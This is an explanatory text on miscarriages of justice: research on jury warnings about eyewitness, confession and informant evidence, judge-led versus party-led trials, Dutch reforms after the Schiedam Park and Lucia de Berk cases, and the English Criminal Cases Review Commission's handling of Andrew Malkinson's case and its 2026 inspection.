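All these experiments compare strong evidence with weak evidence, but a witness with a poor view may still pick the right person. Skalon and Beaudry (2020), in *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence*, avoided this problem by using recordings of 16 real eyewitnesses whose accuracy they knew. Their 232 participants could tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones to some extent when the lineup was fair, and less well when it was suggestive. The instruction used in the Australian state of Victoria did not help, and when the lineup was suggestive, participants who had read it were more willing to believe the witness.

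### Teaching jurors before they hear the witness

Helm argues that ordinary warnings come too late. According to the story model, jurors build their story while they listen, so a warning at the end of the trial reaches people who already have one. They may then decide how much the warning matters by how well it fits that story. A juror who thinks the defendant is guilty can accept that confident witnesses are sometimes wrong and still conclude that this one is right. Helm also argues that judges state conclusions without the reasons or examples jurors need to apply them.

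She tested this with 411 British adults, who read a case loosely based on Hallam's. In the strong version, two witnesses independently named the defendant straight after the killing. In the weak version, one named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing the name from the first. Eight memory experts read the weak version, and none thought it proved guilt. Participants got either no direction, a brief one like *Turnbull*'s, or a "training" direction that described experiments on false memories and explained how they arise, before they saw the evidence. The brief direction did not significantly change verdicts.

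Pawlenko and colleagues tried another form of teaching in 2013. Before reading about a murder trial, students looked at 24 slides on how to assess the interview, the lineup and the conditions during the crime. The table shows guilty verdicts in their study, as Papailiou and colleagues report them, alongside those for Helm's training direction and the New Jersey instruction.

| Form of warning | Strong evidence: without → with the warning | Weak evidence: without → with the warning |
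|---|---|---|
| New Jersey instruction | 26% → 12% | 23% → 9% |
| Slides before the trial | about 30% → 55% | about 30% → 16% |
| Helm's training direction | 72% → 73% | 41% → 24% |

"Without" means a standard instruction in the first two rows and no direction in the third. Both kinds of teaching had the effect a warning should have, but the evidence is preliminary. The widening gap in Helm's experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and her direction explained the same kind of memory error she had written into the weak case. Neither experiment shows that early timing made the difference, because Helm gave every direction before the evidence and Pawlenko's team compared slides with ordinary instructions. It is also unclear who would present slides in a real courtroom, and jurors might take them as a hint if the judge presented them.

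Some shorter instructions have also done better. Jones (2015), in *Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification*, condensed New Jersey's text, added prompts about how each factor affects accuracy, and stopped tailoring it to the case. Mock jurors who received this version gave more weight to how well the witness had seen the culprit. Jones and Penrod (2018), in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, reported the same improvement but wanted more research before courts adopt the instruction. *Keep it simple* describes experiments on jurors' mistake of taking a witness's confidence in court as seriously as her confidence right after the lineup. When the witness was very confident only in court, jurors given part of the New Jersey instruction thought guilt was less likely.

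Expert witnesses could explain memory in more detail and answer questions about it. American courts often allow this, but English courts usually refuse because they consider ordinary memory to be within jurors' own experience. In most studies, experts have made jurors more sceptical without improving their judgment. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review in which expert testimony increased scepticism in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, but improved judgment in only two of the eight where this could be assessed. Jones and colleagues' 2017 experiment had the same result. One study found that an expert called by one side improved jurors' judgment, whereas one appointed by the court only made them more sceptical. People may examine an expert's claims more carefully when they suspect bias.

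### Confessions and prison informants

Jurors need different help with confessions because they usually don't know why an innocent person would confess. *Comparing Judicial Instructions About Confession Evidence in a Criminal Case* reports an experiment in which 314 people read a murder trial that depended on a confession. In the strong case, the police had recorded their entire questioning of a sober suspect. In the weak case, they had used coercive tactics, such as lying about the evidence. After a general instruction, 74% of participants convicted in the strong case and 64% in the weak one. After an instruction that explained what makes confessions reliable or unreliable, 78% convicted in the strong case and 60% in the weak one.

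The gap grew from 10 points to 18, which the study presents as the first evidence that an instruction can improve jurors' judgment of confessions. But if the four groups were of similar size, the eight-point increase could easily be due to chance. More worryingly, 60% of people still convicted on a coerced confession after hearing what was wrong with it. Of those who thought the confession was involuntary, 30% convicted anyway.

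Testimony from jailhouse informants also calls for a warning. A jury in the British Virgin Islands convicted William Labrador of murder, relying heavily on a cellmate's evidence. In 2003 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, quashed the conviction. It held that a judge should point out any sign that a jailhouse informant has an improper motive and then advise jurors to be cautious.

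Warning jurors about a witness's motive may not achieve much. In 2008, Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues gave mock jurors trial transcripts in which an informant or an accomplice reported a confession, and told half of them that the witness would gain by testifying. Both kinds of witness made a guilty verdict more likely, and knowing about the reward made no difference. This suggests that jurors can know about the deal and still believe a good story. The researchers did not test a warning from a judge, which might carry more weight than a fact in a transcript.

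### Real juries and the judge's other powers

Most of these participants read or watched a short trial alone, and their verdicts had no real consequences. Real jurors deliberate, and one who remembers the warning can remind the others. That could matter a good deal, because people often forget instructions. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a 2024 experiment on a different warning, a quarter of mock jurors didn't remember hearing the warning when researchers asked.

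In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, Bergold, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of deliberation by showing a re-enacted trial for attempted rape to 79 juries of five to nine people. The New Jersey instruction did not change the verdicts of individual jurors or of juries. Juries convicted more often when the police had run the lineup properly, with or without the instruction, but they also convicted more often when conditions at the crime, such as the presence of a weapon, made the identification less reliable. With 79 verdicts, the study could have missed a modest effect. It is still evidence against the idea that deliberation makes a warning work when individual jurors fail to use it.

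A better argument for warnings is that the duty to give them also affects judges. To give a proper *Turnbull* direction, a judge has to list the weaknesses of the identification, and may realise while doing so that the case is too weak to continue. If the judge leaves out an important weakness, the defence has a ground of appeal, which it would not have if the jury had overlooked the same point. New Jersey's hearings also let a judge exclude an identification before any juror hears it. No mock-jury experiment measures these effects, and nobody seems to have counted how many weak cases English judges stop because of *Turnbull*.

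Judges can get this wrong too, as in Hallam's case. They are not memory experts and can only list the weaknesses they know about.

Papailiou and his co-authors suggest letting judges omit the warning about lineups when the police followed good procedure, so that jurors hear it only about weaker identifications. In their experiment, this would have produced conviction rates of 26% on the strong identification and 9% on the weak one, though the result might not hold in real trials. The improvement would come entirely from the judge's decision about when to warn jurors, who would be no better at judging lineups themselves.

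## Judge-led and party-led trials

In England, the United States and other countries with adversarial, or party-led, trials, the prosecution and the defence each gather evidence and question witnesses, and a mostly passive judge or jury decides between them. A judge who warns jurors about a weak witness in such a trial usually had no part in finding that witness. In inquisitorial, or judge-led, systems, which developed in continental Europe, officials collect the evidence for and against the suspect in a single file. The judges read the file before the trial, do most of the questioning and then decide the case, in some countries together with lay members.

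Many countries mix judge-led and party-led methods. Belgium tries its most serious crimes before a jury of 12, and England, where trials are party-led, has a review commission that does its own investigations of closed cases.

In 1958 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that someone who investigates and judges alone soon settles on a familiar explanation, and that hearing two advocates keeps the question open for longer. Defenders of the judge-led trial reply that its outcome depends less on which side can afford the better lawyer. In a judge-led trial, judges who have read a file that the police built around one suspect may take what they hear in court as confirmation of it. In a party-led trial, a defence that lacks money or records may have no convincing rival account to offer, as in the Horizon cases.

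### Experiments on the two forms

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, working with Allan Lind, tested Fuller's claim in 1972. They led some participants to expect guilt by first giving them similar cases in which the defendant was clearly at fault. All participants then judged an ambiguous assault case. Either one neutral person or two opposing advocates presented the same facts. The expectation influenced judgments less when two advocates presented the facts.

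This supports Fuller, but the researchers supplied the facts and gave both sides a competent advocate. The neutral version also differed from a continental trial because the participants had no file to read and asked no questions.

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had law students play lawyers who acquired facts one at a time, and controlled how many of those facts favoured the client. Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones when the early facts went against their client. The extra searching would help an innocent defendant whose case looks bad at first, but it also made the weaker side look stronger than the facts justified, which would help a guilty defendant too.

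Partisan lawyers can also distort the evidence. In two experiments with about 50 students each, the students watched a film of a fight, and another student playing a lawyer then interviewed them. Those interviewed by a lawyer for one side slanted their testimony towards that side a week later. Lawyers' own judgment shifts as well. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes they were overestimating that side's chances, and a reminder to be neutral did not help. Prosecutors have been in their role much longer than that when they decide whether a document could matter to the defence.

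Thibaut and Walker eventually made a more modest claim for the party-led trial than their first experiment suggested. In 1978 they argued that the parties should control how a case is presented when the aim is a fair settlement between them, but that a neutral official should control it when the aim is to find the truth.

Bernd Schünemann, a German professor of criminal law, ran experiments on judge-led trials with working judges. In one, some judges read the investigation file before the evidence at a mock trial and others did not. All 17 judges who had read the file convicted, compared with eight of the 18 who had not. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The result shows that the file swayed the judges but, as with other mock trials, not that it misled them.

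In *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, Schünemann and Bandilla (1989) concluded that the best arrangement would be a judge who questions witnesses actively but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither Germany nor the United States worked that way. Italy moved in this direction the same year, with a code that keeps most of the investigators' records out of the trial judge's file. However, a judge who hasn't read the file may not know what to ask.

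A judge's own earlier decisions may influence the verdict as much as the case file does. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge's brain with science* describes an experiment in which judges who had refused bail themselves were almost three times as likely to convict as judges who learned that a colleague had refused it. Both groups knew that bail had been refused, so the difference probably came from having made the decision. Rassin gave each of 105 Dutch criminal judges one of two versions of a case file, which differed only in details that proved nothing about guilt. Those details affected how many judges were convinced of guilt, and the convinced judges tended to prefer further inquiries that would confirm it. In a judge-led trial, that preference can affect which evidence the court sees.

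### Anchored narratives

In the early 1990s, the Dutch legal psychologists Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag developed the theory of anchored narratives by studying criminal cases in the Netherlands whose outcomes they considered dubious. Bex and Verheij (2020), in *Stories about Evidence*, trace the theory to the experiments behind the story model, which had shown how dangerous a well-told story can be in court.

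According to the theory, evidence supports part of a story only through a general rule that people accept, called an anchor. For example, a woman's testimony that she saw her neighbour leave the victim's house places him there if people usually recognise their neighbours. This rule seems so obvious that nobody mentions it. If the defence challenges it, the prosecution has to explain why it holds in this case, perhaps because the street was well lit. That explanation is a smaller story and needs its own anchors. The process stops at a rule that nobody disputes, but that rule may still be false, or may not apply on that evening even if it is generally true.

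Even when each anchor is good, the story as a whole is less certain than any single anchor. If a story has five essential parts, each resting on a rule that holds 95 times in 100, and the exceptions are independent, all five rules will hold together only about 77 times in 100.

Wagenaar, van Koppen and Crombag wanted every essential part of the story to have an anchor, with the anchors independent of one another. They also held that a court should not convict if a rival story is anchored equally well, and that the verdict should state the chosen story and its anchors. But their theory has no measure of how safe an anchor must be. An anchor can also be a false rule that people agree on, such as that nobody confesses to a murder they did not commit.

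The current version of scenario theory puts more weight on comparison. *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law*, by Mackor and van Koppen, requires fact-finders to build several scenarios that could explain the evidence and judge them against each other. Elsewhere, van Koppen and Mackor distinguish between explaining known facts and predicting new ones. Peter Manuel's confession is an example of the second, because it led police to a body they had not found.

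### The Schiedam Park murder

In June 2000, somebody attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. A 10-year-old girl died, and her friend, an 11-year-old boy, survived. Police came to suspect Kees B., a passer-by who had called for help. He confessed in custody and withdrew the confession a day later. The boy's description of the attacker did not fit Kees B.

Dutch law bars conviction on a confession alone, but the judges found enough other evidence to support this one. A Rotterdam court convicted the suspect in 2001, and the appeal court in The Hague convicted him again in 2002 and sentenced him to 18 years. The laboratory had found none of his DNA at the scene, but it had found two traces that pointed to an unknown third person. Cleiren, in *Vijftien jaar na de evaluatie van de Schiedammer parkmoord* (2021), notes that the possibility of another culprit came up explicitly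 at both trials. The judges could have ordered more investigation, but they still preferred the confession.

In August 2004 another man told the authorities that he had been involved. A few weeks later the Supreme Court nonetheless rejected Kees B.'s request to reopen his case. Further investigation confirmed the other man's role, and a court convicted him in April 2005.

The prosecution service asked Frits Posthumus, a senior prosecutor from Amsterdam, to examine the investigation and prosecution. His report of September 2005 criticised poor cooperation between the agencies, the failure to investigate other scenarios, and tunnel vision. It also found that nobody had been assigned to argue against the leading theory.

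### Organised contradiction

Within two months the police, the prosecution service and the Netherlands Forensic Institute had drawn up a joint reform programme. It applied mainly to the large teams that investigate murders and other grave crimes. Teams had to log their decisions and their reasons for them, and an analyst had to write out alternative scenarios and test the evidence against each. Case files had to include evidence that pointed away from the suspect. Prosecutors' guidelines also began to require police to record questioning in the gravest cases.

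The most unusual measure was organised contradiction, in which someone outside the team reads the case and argues against its conclusions. This could offset a weakness of judge-led systems, where the official file may contain only one story and the defence usually plays a smaller part in the investigation. Unlike a defence lawyer at trial, the outsider can act while the police can still look for another suspect.

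For *Focus in de opsporing*, a 2015 study for the Dutch justice ministry, Liedenbaum, de Poot and colleagues observed investigations in three police units and three prosecution offices and held 64 interviews. They found that two of the three police units used contradiction only in exceptional cases and that the prosecution offices hardly used it. Prosecutors said that a contrarian had to know the whole file and that colleagues had no time for this. They preferred the "reflection chamber", introduced in 2010, where a prosecutor can present doubts about a case to uninvolved colleagues. But tunnel vision leaves prosecutors without doubts, so those affected have little reason to go there.

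Many of the people Liedenbaum and colleagues interviewed thought the reforms had improved the quality of investigations and made teams more aware of tunnel vision. Some complained that teams now kept investigations too broad for fear of choosing "the wrong tunnel". A full team required 25 detectives, and the safeguards barely spread to smaller cases, where some interviewees thought the danger now was. Liedenbaum and colleagues could not tell whether tunnel vision had become less common, because nobody had measured it before 2005. Cleiren, looking back in 2021, also concluded that contradiction had not really become established.

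### Lucia de Berk and the reopening of closed cases

Lucia de Berk was a nurse in The Hague whose colleagues noticed that many deaths and emergencies had happened during her shifts. A statistician told the first court that the odds of this happening by chance were one in 342 million. In 2004 the appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders and sentenced her to life in prison.

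The appeal court wrote that it had not relied on any statistical calculation. It found that de Berk had poisoned certain patients, above all a baby with the heart drug digoxin, and then required less proof for the others. The statistician Peter Grünwald argues on his web page *The Case of Lucia de B. should be reopened* that statistics still played a central role. Critics also pointed out that doctors had labelled some deaths suspicious partly because she had been on duty. If that suspicion helped put the ten incidents on the list, they were not independent pieces of evidence.

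In 2006 the prosecution service set up a committee to re-examine closed cases, and in October 2007 the committee advised reopening the case of Lucia de B. DutchNews' *New trial for nurse Lucia de B (update)* (2008) reports that she left prison in April 2008 and that the Supreme Court ordered a retrial that October. A court acquitted her in 2010.

Since 2012 a permanent, independent committee of lawyers, scientists and police experts has advised on whether closed cases deserve further investigation. The same reform made it easier to rely on new expert opinion. But the Supreme Court still reopens a case only for information that the trial judges did not have, and it will not reconsider how they weighed what they knew. The DNA traces in Schiedam would fail this test, because both courts had discussed them. The committee wants a way to reopen "potentially unsafe" convictions, such as those that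 rest largely on a doubtful confession without forensic support. An official evaluation rejected this in 2018, on the ground that reopening should remain exceptional.

### Written reasons

Dutch judges must explain their verdicts in writing, and they began to do so more fully after the Schiedam case. Juries usually give no reasons. The leading European ruling on this difference is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010).

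Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège in 2003 with seven others for the murder of a prominent politician. The jury answered 32 questions, which used the same general wording for every defendant. Four were about Taxquet. The jury answered "yes" to all four, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Part of the police information against him had come from an anonymous informer, whom nobody questioned in court.

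In Taxquet v. Belgium, the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. A judge's directions, precise questions to the jury or a right of appeal can make up for missing reasons. The Court found Taxquet's trial unfair because none of these safeguards was adequate. It contrasted the four questions about him with the 768 put to the jury in an earlier French case.

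It also remarked that, without reasons, nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on the informer. In 2006 one of Taxquet's co-defendants said on television that he had been the informer, that he had passed on another co-defendant's accusations, and that the Belgian state had paid him three million francs. Jurors who believed both the informer and the second co-defendant might have unknowingly counted one source twice. Written reasons would at least have shown whether they did.

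A judge's written reasons can also mislead, because the judge may decide first and then write the argument that best supports the decision. The disclaimer about statistics in the de Berk verdict may have been sincere and still have left out what made the judges suspicious of every other death. Simon and others found that an emerging conclusion changes how people see the evidence, and even a sincere judge writes after this has happened. Still, the detailed reasons helped de Berk's supporters, who could attack the digoxin finding on which so much else depended.

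Written reasons are less likely to reflect how a verdict was reached when someone other than the decision-makers writes them. After an earlier ruling in Taxquet's favour, Belgium required its courts to state the main reasons for a jury's verdict, and in Norway judges sometimes had to explain verdicts on their own. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the outcome in *Taxquet*, doubted that judges who had not taken part in the deliberations could report what the jurors thought.

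Asking judges to give arguments on both sides before they decide might work better. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) asked Swedish judges how far an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility, and had some of them give reasons for and against. This slightly reduced bias among the 239 professional judges but not among the 372 lay judges. Both groups showed little bias to begin with, so the method could not have reduced it much.

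### Why counts of errors cannot rank the systems

Counts of known errors may seem to favour the Netherlands. In 2015 a court was about to retry Martien Hunnik, who had confessed to a killing and whom experts now considered highly suggestible. DutchNews (2015) wrote that his acquittal would make his case the country's sixth major miscarriage of justice since 2000. The United States, with about 19 times as many people, had 147 exonerations in 2024. Taken at face value, these figures put the American yearly rate per head at nearly 20 times the Dutch one.

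The Dutch figure covers only "major" cases, however, while the American registry also includes lesser crimes. Differences in how often wrongful convictions are detected matter even more, as they do when comparing Cook County with other American counties. American prisoners serve longer sentences, which gives lawyers more time and more reason to pursue their cases, and they have many more innocence organisations to help them. Most American convictions also follow guilty pleas, so they can't show how well party-led trials work.

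The title of a 2018 article by van Koppen and Robert Horselenberg translates as "Why there are no miscarriages of justice in Belgium and the Netherlands".

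## The Criminal Cases Review Commission in England, Wales and Northern Ireland

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) is a public body that investigates claims of a wrongful conviction or a wrong sentence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but only the appeal court can overturn either. It began work in 1997, nine years before Dutch prosecutors set up their committee on closed cases. It sent Peter Sullivan's case back to the Court of Appeal.

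### Why Parliament created it

A convicted person in England can normally appeal only once. Before 1997, someone who lost that appeal depended on the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for the police, who could send the case back to the Court of Appeal but rarely did.

In 1975 six men received life sentences for bombing two pubs in Birmingham, largely because of confessions and a forensic test for explosives. The Home Secretary referred their case to the Court of Appeal in 1987. The court upheld the convictions the next year, and the judges said that the longer they heard the case, the surer they became that the jury was right. After a second referral, the court quashed the convictions on 14 March 1991. The government announced a Royal Commission on Criminal Justice the same day, according to the Law Gazette. The commission led to the Criminal Appeal Act 1995, which created the CCRC.

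The Act took the power to refer cases away from a politician, but the same court still hears them, even though it had upheld the Birmingham convictions after an earlier referral.

### From application to referral

In July 2026 HMCPSI, the inspectorate that normally checks the work of prosecutors, published *Criminal Cases Review Commission casework*, which describes how an application moves through the CCRC.

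1. Administrators sort the applications and close those that the CCRC has no power to consider, such as a case that a Scottish court tried.
2. If the applicant has never appealed, a case review manager, who is one of the CCRC's investigators, looks for exceptional circumstances that justify taking the case anyway. The usual one is that the applicant's mental health makes an appeal impossible without help. If the applicant has applied before, the manager looks for anything new and for flaws in the CCRC's earlier reasoning.
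3. A group leader screens the remaining cases, suggests lines of enquiry and estimates the work needed, from less than three days to more than 30.
4. A case review manager gathers documents, commissions any expert tests and drafts a statement of reasons for or against a referral.
5. Commissioners, who come from fields such as law, policing and forensic science, make the decision. One of them can refuse an application, but a referral needs at least three.

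Someone whom the CCRC turns down can apply again, as Peter Sullivan did.

The CCRC can order any public body, including the police, prosecutors and forensic laboratories, to preserve material and hand it over, even if the material is confidential. Since 2016 it has also been able to ask a judge to order private companies and individuals to do the same. It can require a police force to appoint an officer to investigate on its behalf, but it can't force a witness to answer questions. Convicted people in England have only a weak right to see the police file, so the CCRC is often the only body outside the police and prosecution that can find evidence the jury never heard.

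The CCRC can refer a conviction only if there is a "real possibility" that the appeal court would not uphold it. In *Pearson*, the High Court explained that this means more than "an outside chance or a bare possibility" but can be less than a probability. The possibility must normally come from evidence or argument that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal, and the applicant should normally have appealed already. The CCRC can waive both conditions in exceptional circumstances.

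A referral counts as a full appeal, so the prisoner doesn't need the court's permission. The Court of Appeal must quash a conviction it considers "unsafe". A conviction can be unsafe because it is or may be wrong, and sometimes because the trial was seriously unfair. The commissioners therefore have to predict how judges will apply a fairly open-ended word.

### The record since 1997

The CCRC's *Record number of applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026) reports more than 900 referrals since 1997. The CCRC has received well over 30,000 applications in that time, so it has referred a little under 3% of them. The table shows the inspectorate's figures for the last five years and the referral rate calculated from them.

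| Year | Applications | Referrals | Referrals per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1,198 | 26 | 2.2 |
| 2022–23 | 1,424 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 2023–24 | 1,629 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 2024–25 | 1,541 | 31 | 2.0 |
| 2025–26 | 1,841 | 45 | 2.4 |

The rate for any one year is only approximate, because a referral often comes from an application made years earlier. Applications reached a record in 2025–26, and the 45 referrals were well above the low of about a dozen in 2017. Not all 45 involved someone who might be innocent, because some referrals concern only the sentence. One in 2026 was for a drug supplier whose judge had miscalculated his term by about three months.

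Historically, the courts have allowed roughly two-thirds of the appeals that the CCRC has referred, but recent success rates are higher. The inspectorate gives rates above 89% for 2021–22 and 2022–23, then a fall, and 77.8% for 2025–26 up to mid-March. Groups of linked cases raise the rate. CCRC's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer* reports that the courts have quashed the convictions in all 17 referrals connected with Derek Ridgewell, a corrupt detective in the British Transport Police. The latest two men had pleaded guilty to attempted theft in 1972, the day after he stopped them at a London Underground station. Because they had pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court, they had no ordinary right to appeal against conviction.

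The CCRC could have a high success rate even if it referred every case with a real chance of succeeding. Critics sometimes take a high rate as proof that it refers only the safest cases, because the test requires less than a probability of success. But suppose that 45 cases in a year have a real chance, of which 40 are almost certain to succeed and five have a one-in-four chance. If the CCRC refers them all, the court will allow about 41, a success rate of over 90%. A better measure of excessive caution would be the number of applications the CCRC refused that deserved a referral, but, as Sullivan's case showed, such mistakes are hard to count.

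### Andrew Malkinson

In July 2003 a man attacked a woman in Salford, near Manchester, strangled her until she lost consciousness and raped her. Police arrested Andrew Malkinson two weeks later because they thought he resembled her description of the attacker. She picked him out at an identification parade, and two other witnesses said they had seen him near the scene. No physical evidence connected him to the attack. She remembered scratching her attacker's face, but Malkinson had no such scratch, so the prosecution's case depended on her being mistaken about the scratch but still having identified the right man. In February 2004 a jury convicted him by ten votes to two, and the judge imposed a life sentence with a minimum term of just over six years.

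The jury heard three witnesses who appeared to support one another. But the police had arrested Malkinson because of a resemblance, so the victim's choice had the same weakness as choices in the look-alike lineups. The police had also failed to disclose that both of the other witnesses had convictions for dishonesty, and had not disclosed a photograph that undermined the victim's identification.

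The Court of Appeal dismissed Malkinson's appeal in 2006. The next year, scientists re-examined the victim's top and found a man's DNA in what the Law Commission describes as a "crime-specific location". It came from neither Malkinson nor the victim's boyfriend. The police database contained no match at the time.

Malkinson applied to the CCRC in 2009. In 2012 it refused to refer his case or order more forensic tests, amid concerns about the cost, according to The Press and Journal. He applied again in 2018 with the help of APPEAL, a charity that investigates wrongful convictions, and the CCRC refused in 2020. He left prison that December after 17 years, more than ten beyond his minimum term. APPEAL then obtained new DNA evidence and submitted a third application in 2021. Further testing by the CCRC matched the DNA to another man, and it referred the case to the Court of Appeal in January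 2023. The court quashed the convictions that July, relying on the undisclosed evidence as well as the DNA. The other man was convicted in April 2026.

After the 2023 judgment, the CCRC explained that the first application came before current DNA techniques existed and that the second had concentrated on the identification procedure. But Chris Henley, a senior barrister whom the CCRC then asked to review its handling of the case, found a "complete failure to get to grips with" what the DNA might mean, according to the Law Gazette. His 130-page report was published in July 2024. Henley's chambers, Mountford Chambers, lists failures to obtain the police file during all three reviews. During the second, the CCRC had concerns that the police had broken the official code when they collected the identification evidence, and Henley thought this alone should have made it ask for the file. The CCRC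 did not arrange a meeting with APPEAL to discuss the charity's proposed tests. ITV News' *Wrongly jailed Andrew Malkinson ‘could have been freed decade earlier’ review finds* (2024) reports that the CCRC considered refusing a third time.

The CCRC's explanation is partly fair, since no one could name the other man in 2009, but a referral did not require his name. The CCRC had to decide whether the appeal court might doubt the conviction after learning that another man's DNA was on the victim's clothing, in a place that mattered to the attack.

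The story the jury accepted probably affected how the CCRC judged that DNA and what else it looked for. A reviewer who starts from the verdict can find many harmless explanations for an unknown man's DNA, such as a stranger brushing against the victim earlier that day. Someone who starts with the DNA would ask whose it is and whether a witness's choice of a lookalike is strong enough to outweigh it. The CCRC seems to have begun with the verdict, so it had little reason to pay for tests or ask for the file. Without the file, it couldn't discover that the supporting witnesses were weaker than the jury had believed. Similarly, the convinced Dutch judges in Rassin's study preferred inquiries that would confirm their view.

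Relying on the applicant to say what went wrong made this worse. Malkinson could complain about the identification parade, which he had attended, but not about a photograph he didn't know existed.

### Warnings and resignations

The CCRC had already made a similar mistake. According to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law and justice, an internal review in February 2013 found that the CCRC had failed to order DNA tests that could have cleared another prisoner, Victor Nealon, a decade sooner. The review came five years before Malkinson's second application.

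Helen Pitcher, who had chaired the CCRC since 2018, apologised when Henley's report came out. An independent panel then found that the CCRC had failed Malkinson, and the justice minister began the formal process of removing Pitcher. She resigned in January 2025. In May the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Leadership of the Criminal Cases Review Commission* concluded that the leadership had "shown a remarkable inability to learn from its own mistakes". Karen Kneller, the chief executive for 12 years, resigned in July. By then the government had appointed Vera Baird, a former Solicitor General and Victims' Commissioner, as interim chair.

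New leaders can't correct earlier refusals unless somebody reopens them. The CCRC has announced that it will re-examine almost 5,500 rejected cases to see whether newer DNA methods could help. The Justice Gap's *‘The CCRC’s re-examination of thousands of cases isn’t enough to restore confidence’* argues that the scope is too narrow. The review is still unusually valuable because it could show roughly how often the CCRC has refused people whom DNA can clear. It won't reveal anything about refusals in cases without usable DNA, which are probably the majority.

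### The 2026 inspection

Baird invited the prosecution inspectorate to examine how the CCRC reviews its cases. The inspectors read 60 files, nearly all closed in 2025, and interviewed staff. They judged that the case review managers had made the right recommendation in all 60, though often by a convoluted route. They also wrote that the CCRC was not a failing organisation.

They also made 34 recommendations, all of which the CCRC accepted. Their main criticism was that nobody proactively checked the quality of the casework. Managers reviewed cases at six weeks and ten months, and a committee considered those older than two years, but these reviews mostly monitored delay and procedure. No one routinely checked whether the group leader had screened a case well or whether the legal research, much of it done by interns, was right. Staff often waited months for other bodies to send documents and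 seldom escalated the requests.

The inspectors thought staff made unnecessary enquiries in too many cases. They wanted every case to have a written strategy from the start, and proposed a fast track for cases where the group leader sees enough at screening to recommend refusal. This seems to contradict Henley, who found too little investigation, but both could be right if staff do a lot of unfocused work and still miss the document that matters. However, the police file and the DNA tests in Malkinson's case would also have seemed unnecessary to somebody who accepted the verdict. A fast track could save a lot of time in hopeless cases, but it would make the first reader's impression of the trial account more important.

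Critics objected to the choice of files. The Justice Gap quotes Emma Torr of APPEAL as saying that the inspection "completely fails to consider complex appeal cases", a criticism the sample supports.

| Kind of application | Files inspected |
|---|---|
| Outside the CCRC's powers | 4 |
| No earlier appeal | 18 |
| Repeat application | 10 |
| Review needing up to 3 days' work | 13 |
| Review needing about 10 days | 9 |
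| Review needing up to 30 days | 6 |
| Review needing more than 30 days | 0 |

The inspectorate explained that the CCRC had not finished any of the most complex cases in the period it sampled. This reasonably explains the gap, but it is also worrying. The number of cases more than two years old had passed 100 for the first time. When reporters asked Anthony Rogers, the chief inspector, whether the CCRC was "parking" its difficult cases, he replied that he had seen no evidence of it, but a sample of finished cases with no complex ones was unlikely to show any.

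Even for simple cases, the inspectors' finding of no wrong recommendations in 60 files gives limited reassurance. The true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean roughly 90 wrong recommendations among last year's 1,841 applications. The inspectors also judged the CCRC's reasoning mainly from its own files, where a refusal can look sound because nobody obtained the evidence that would have undermined it.

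Dennis Eady, who runs Cardiff University's Innocence Project, objected to the choice of inspector. He blames prosecutors for failing to filter out weak cases, and compared the arrangement to asking polluters to check on the agency responsible for clean water. The comparison is a little unfair, since the inspectorate is independent of the prosecutors it inspects. But its experience is in judging how well lawyers handle a case before a verdict, whereas the CCRC has to find problems that everybody missed.

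### The argument over the real possibility test

Many of the CCRC's critics think that the test for referrals is a deeper problem than its management. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The commissioners must predict what the Court of Appeal will do, instead of deciding for themselves whether a conviction may be wrong.
2. The court is too reluctant to overturn a jury's verdict.
3. Commissioners who have to predict the decisions of a reluctant court become too deferential, so they refuse doubtful convictions and investigate too narrowly.
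4. If they made up their own minds instead, they would find and refer more wrongful convictions, and the court would quash them.

The Act makes the referral test predictive. Graham Zellick, a former CCRC chair, defends the test and thinks reform should start with the Court of Appeal. The Justice Gap's *Former CCRC chair says problem isn’t controversial referral test* reports his view that the court is an "uneven tribunal" and that many of its judges have little experience of criminal law. He also thinks it has almost stopped quashing convictions for "lurking doubt", which means that the judges feel uneasy about a verdict although there is no fresh evidence.

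The Law Commission has proposed one such change. If the court admits fresh evidence that could have led the jury to acquit, it would have to quash the conviction and order a retrial unless one were impossible or impracticable. The judges would then have less room to decide that the new evidence makes no difference.

The two sides disagree most about whether prediction makes the CCRC deferential. In 2021 the Westminster Commission on Miscarriages of Justice, an inquiry set up by a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that it did. Penney Lewis, the law commissioner for criminal law, says the Law Commission received persuasive evidence that the test can make the CCRC "focus its investigations too narrowly" and overlook evidence of innocence. Zellick calls the idea of a culture of undue deference "absurd". He blames the CCRC's budget, remote working, the role of its chair and the terms on which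 commissioners work. Commissioners were once mostly full-time and salaried but are now largely part-time and paid fees, a change that also concerned the Westminster Commission.

Malkinson's case supports Zellick on one point, that the referral test was not the obstacle. The DNA was new, powerful evidence, and Henley thought that the CCRC should have referred the case much earlier. Zellick attributes the failure to poor understanding of the law and of the DNA. But Lewis is mostly concerned with an earlier stage, when staff decide what to look for. An investigator who keeps asking what would persuade the Court of Appeal may not request a police file without already having a reason to think it contains something decisive. The 2012 refusal to pay for more DNA tests fits both explanations equally well. One case can't show which is right, and neither side has compared investigations under different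 referral tests.

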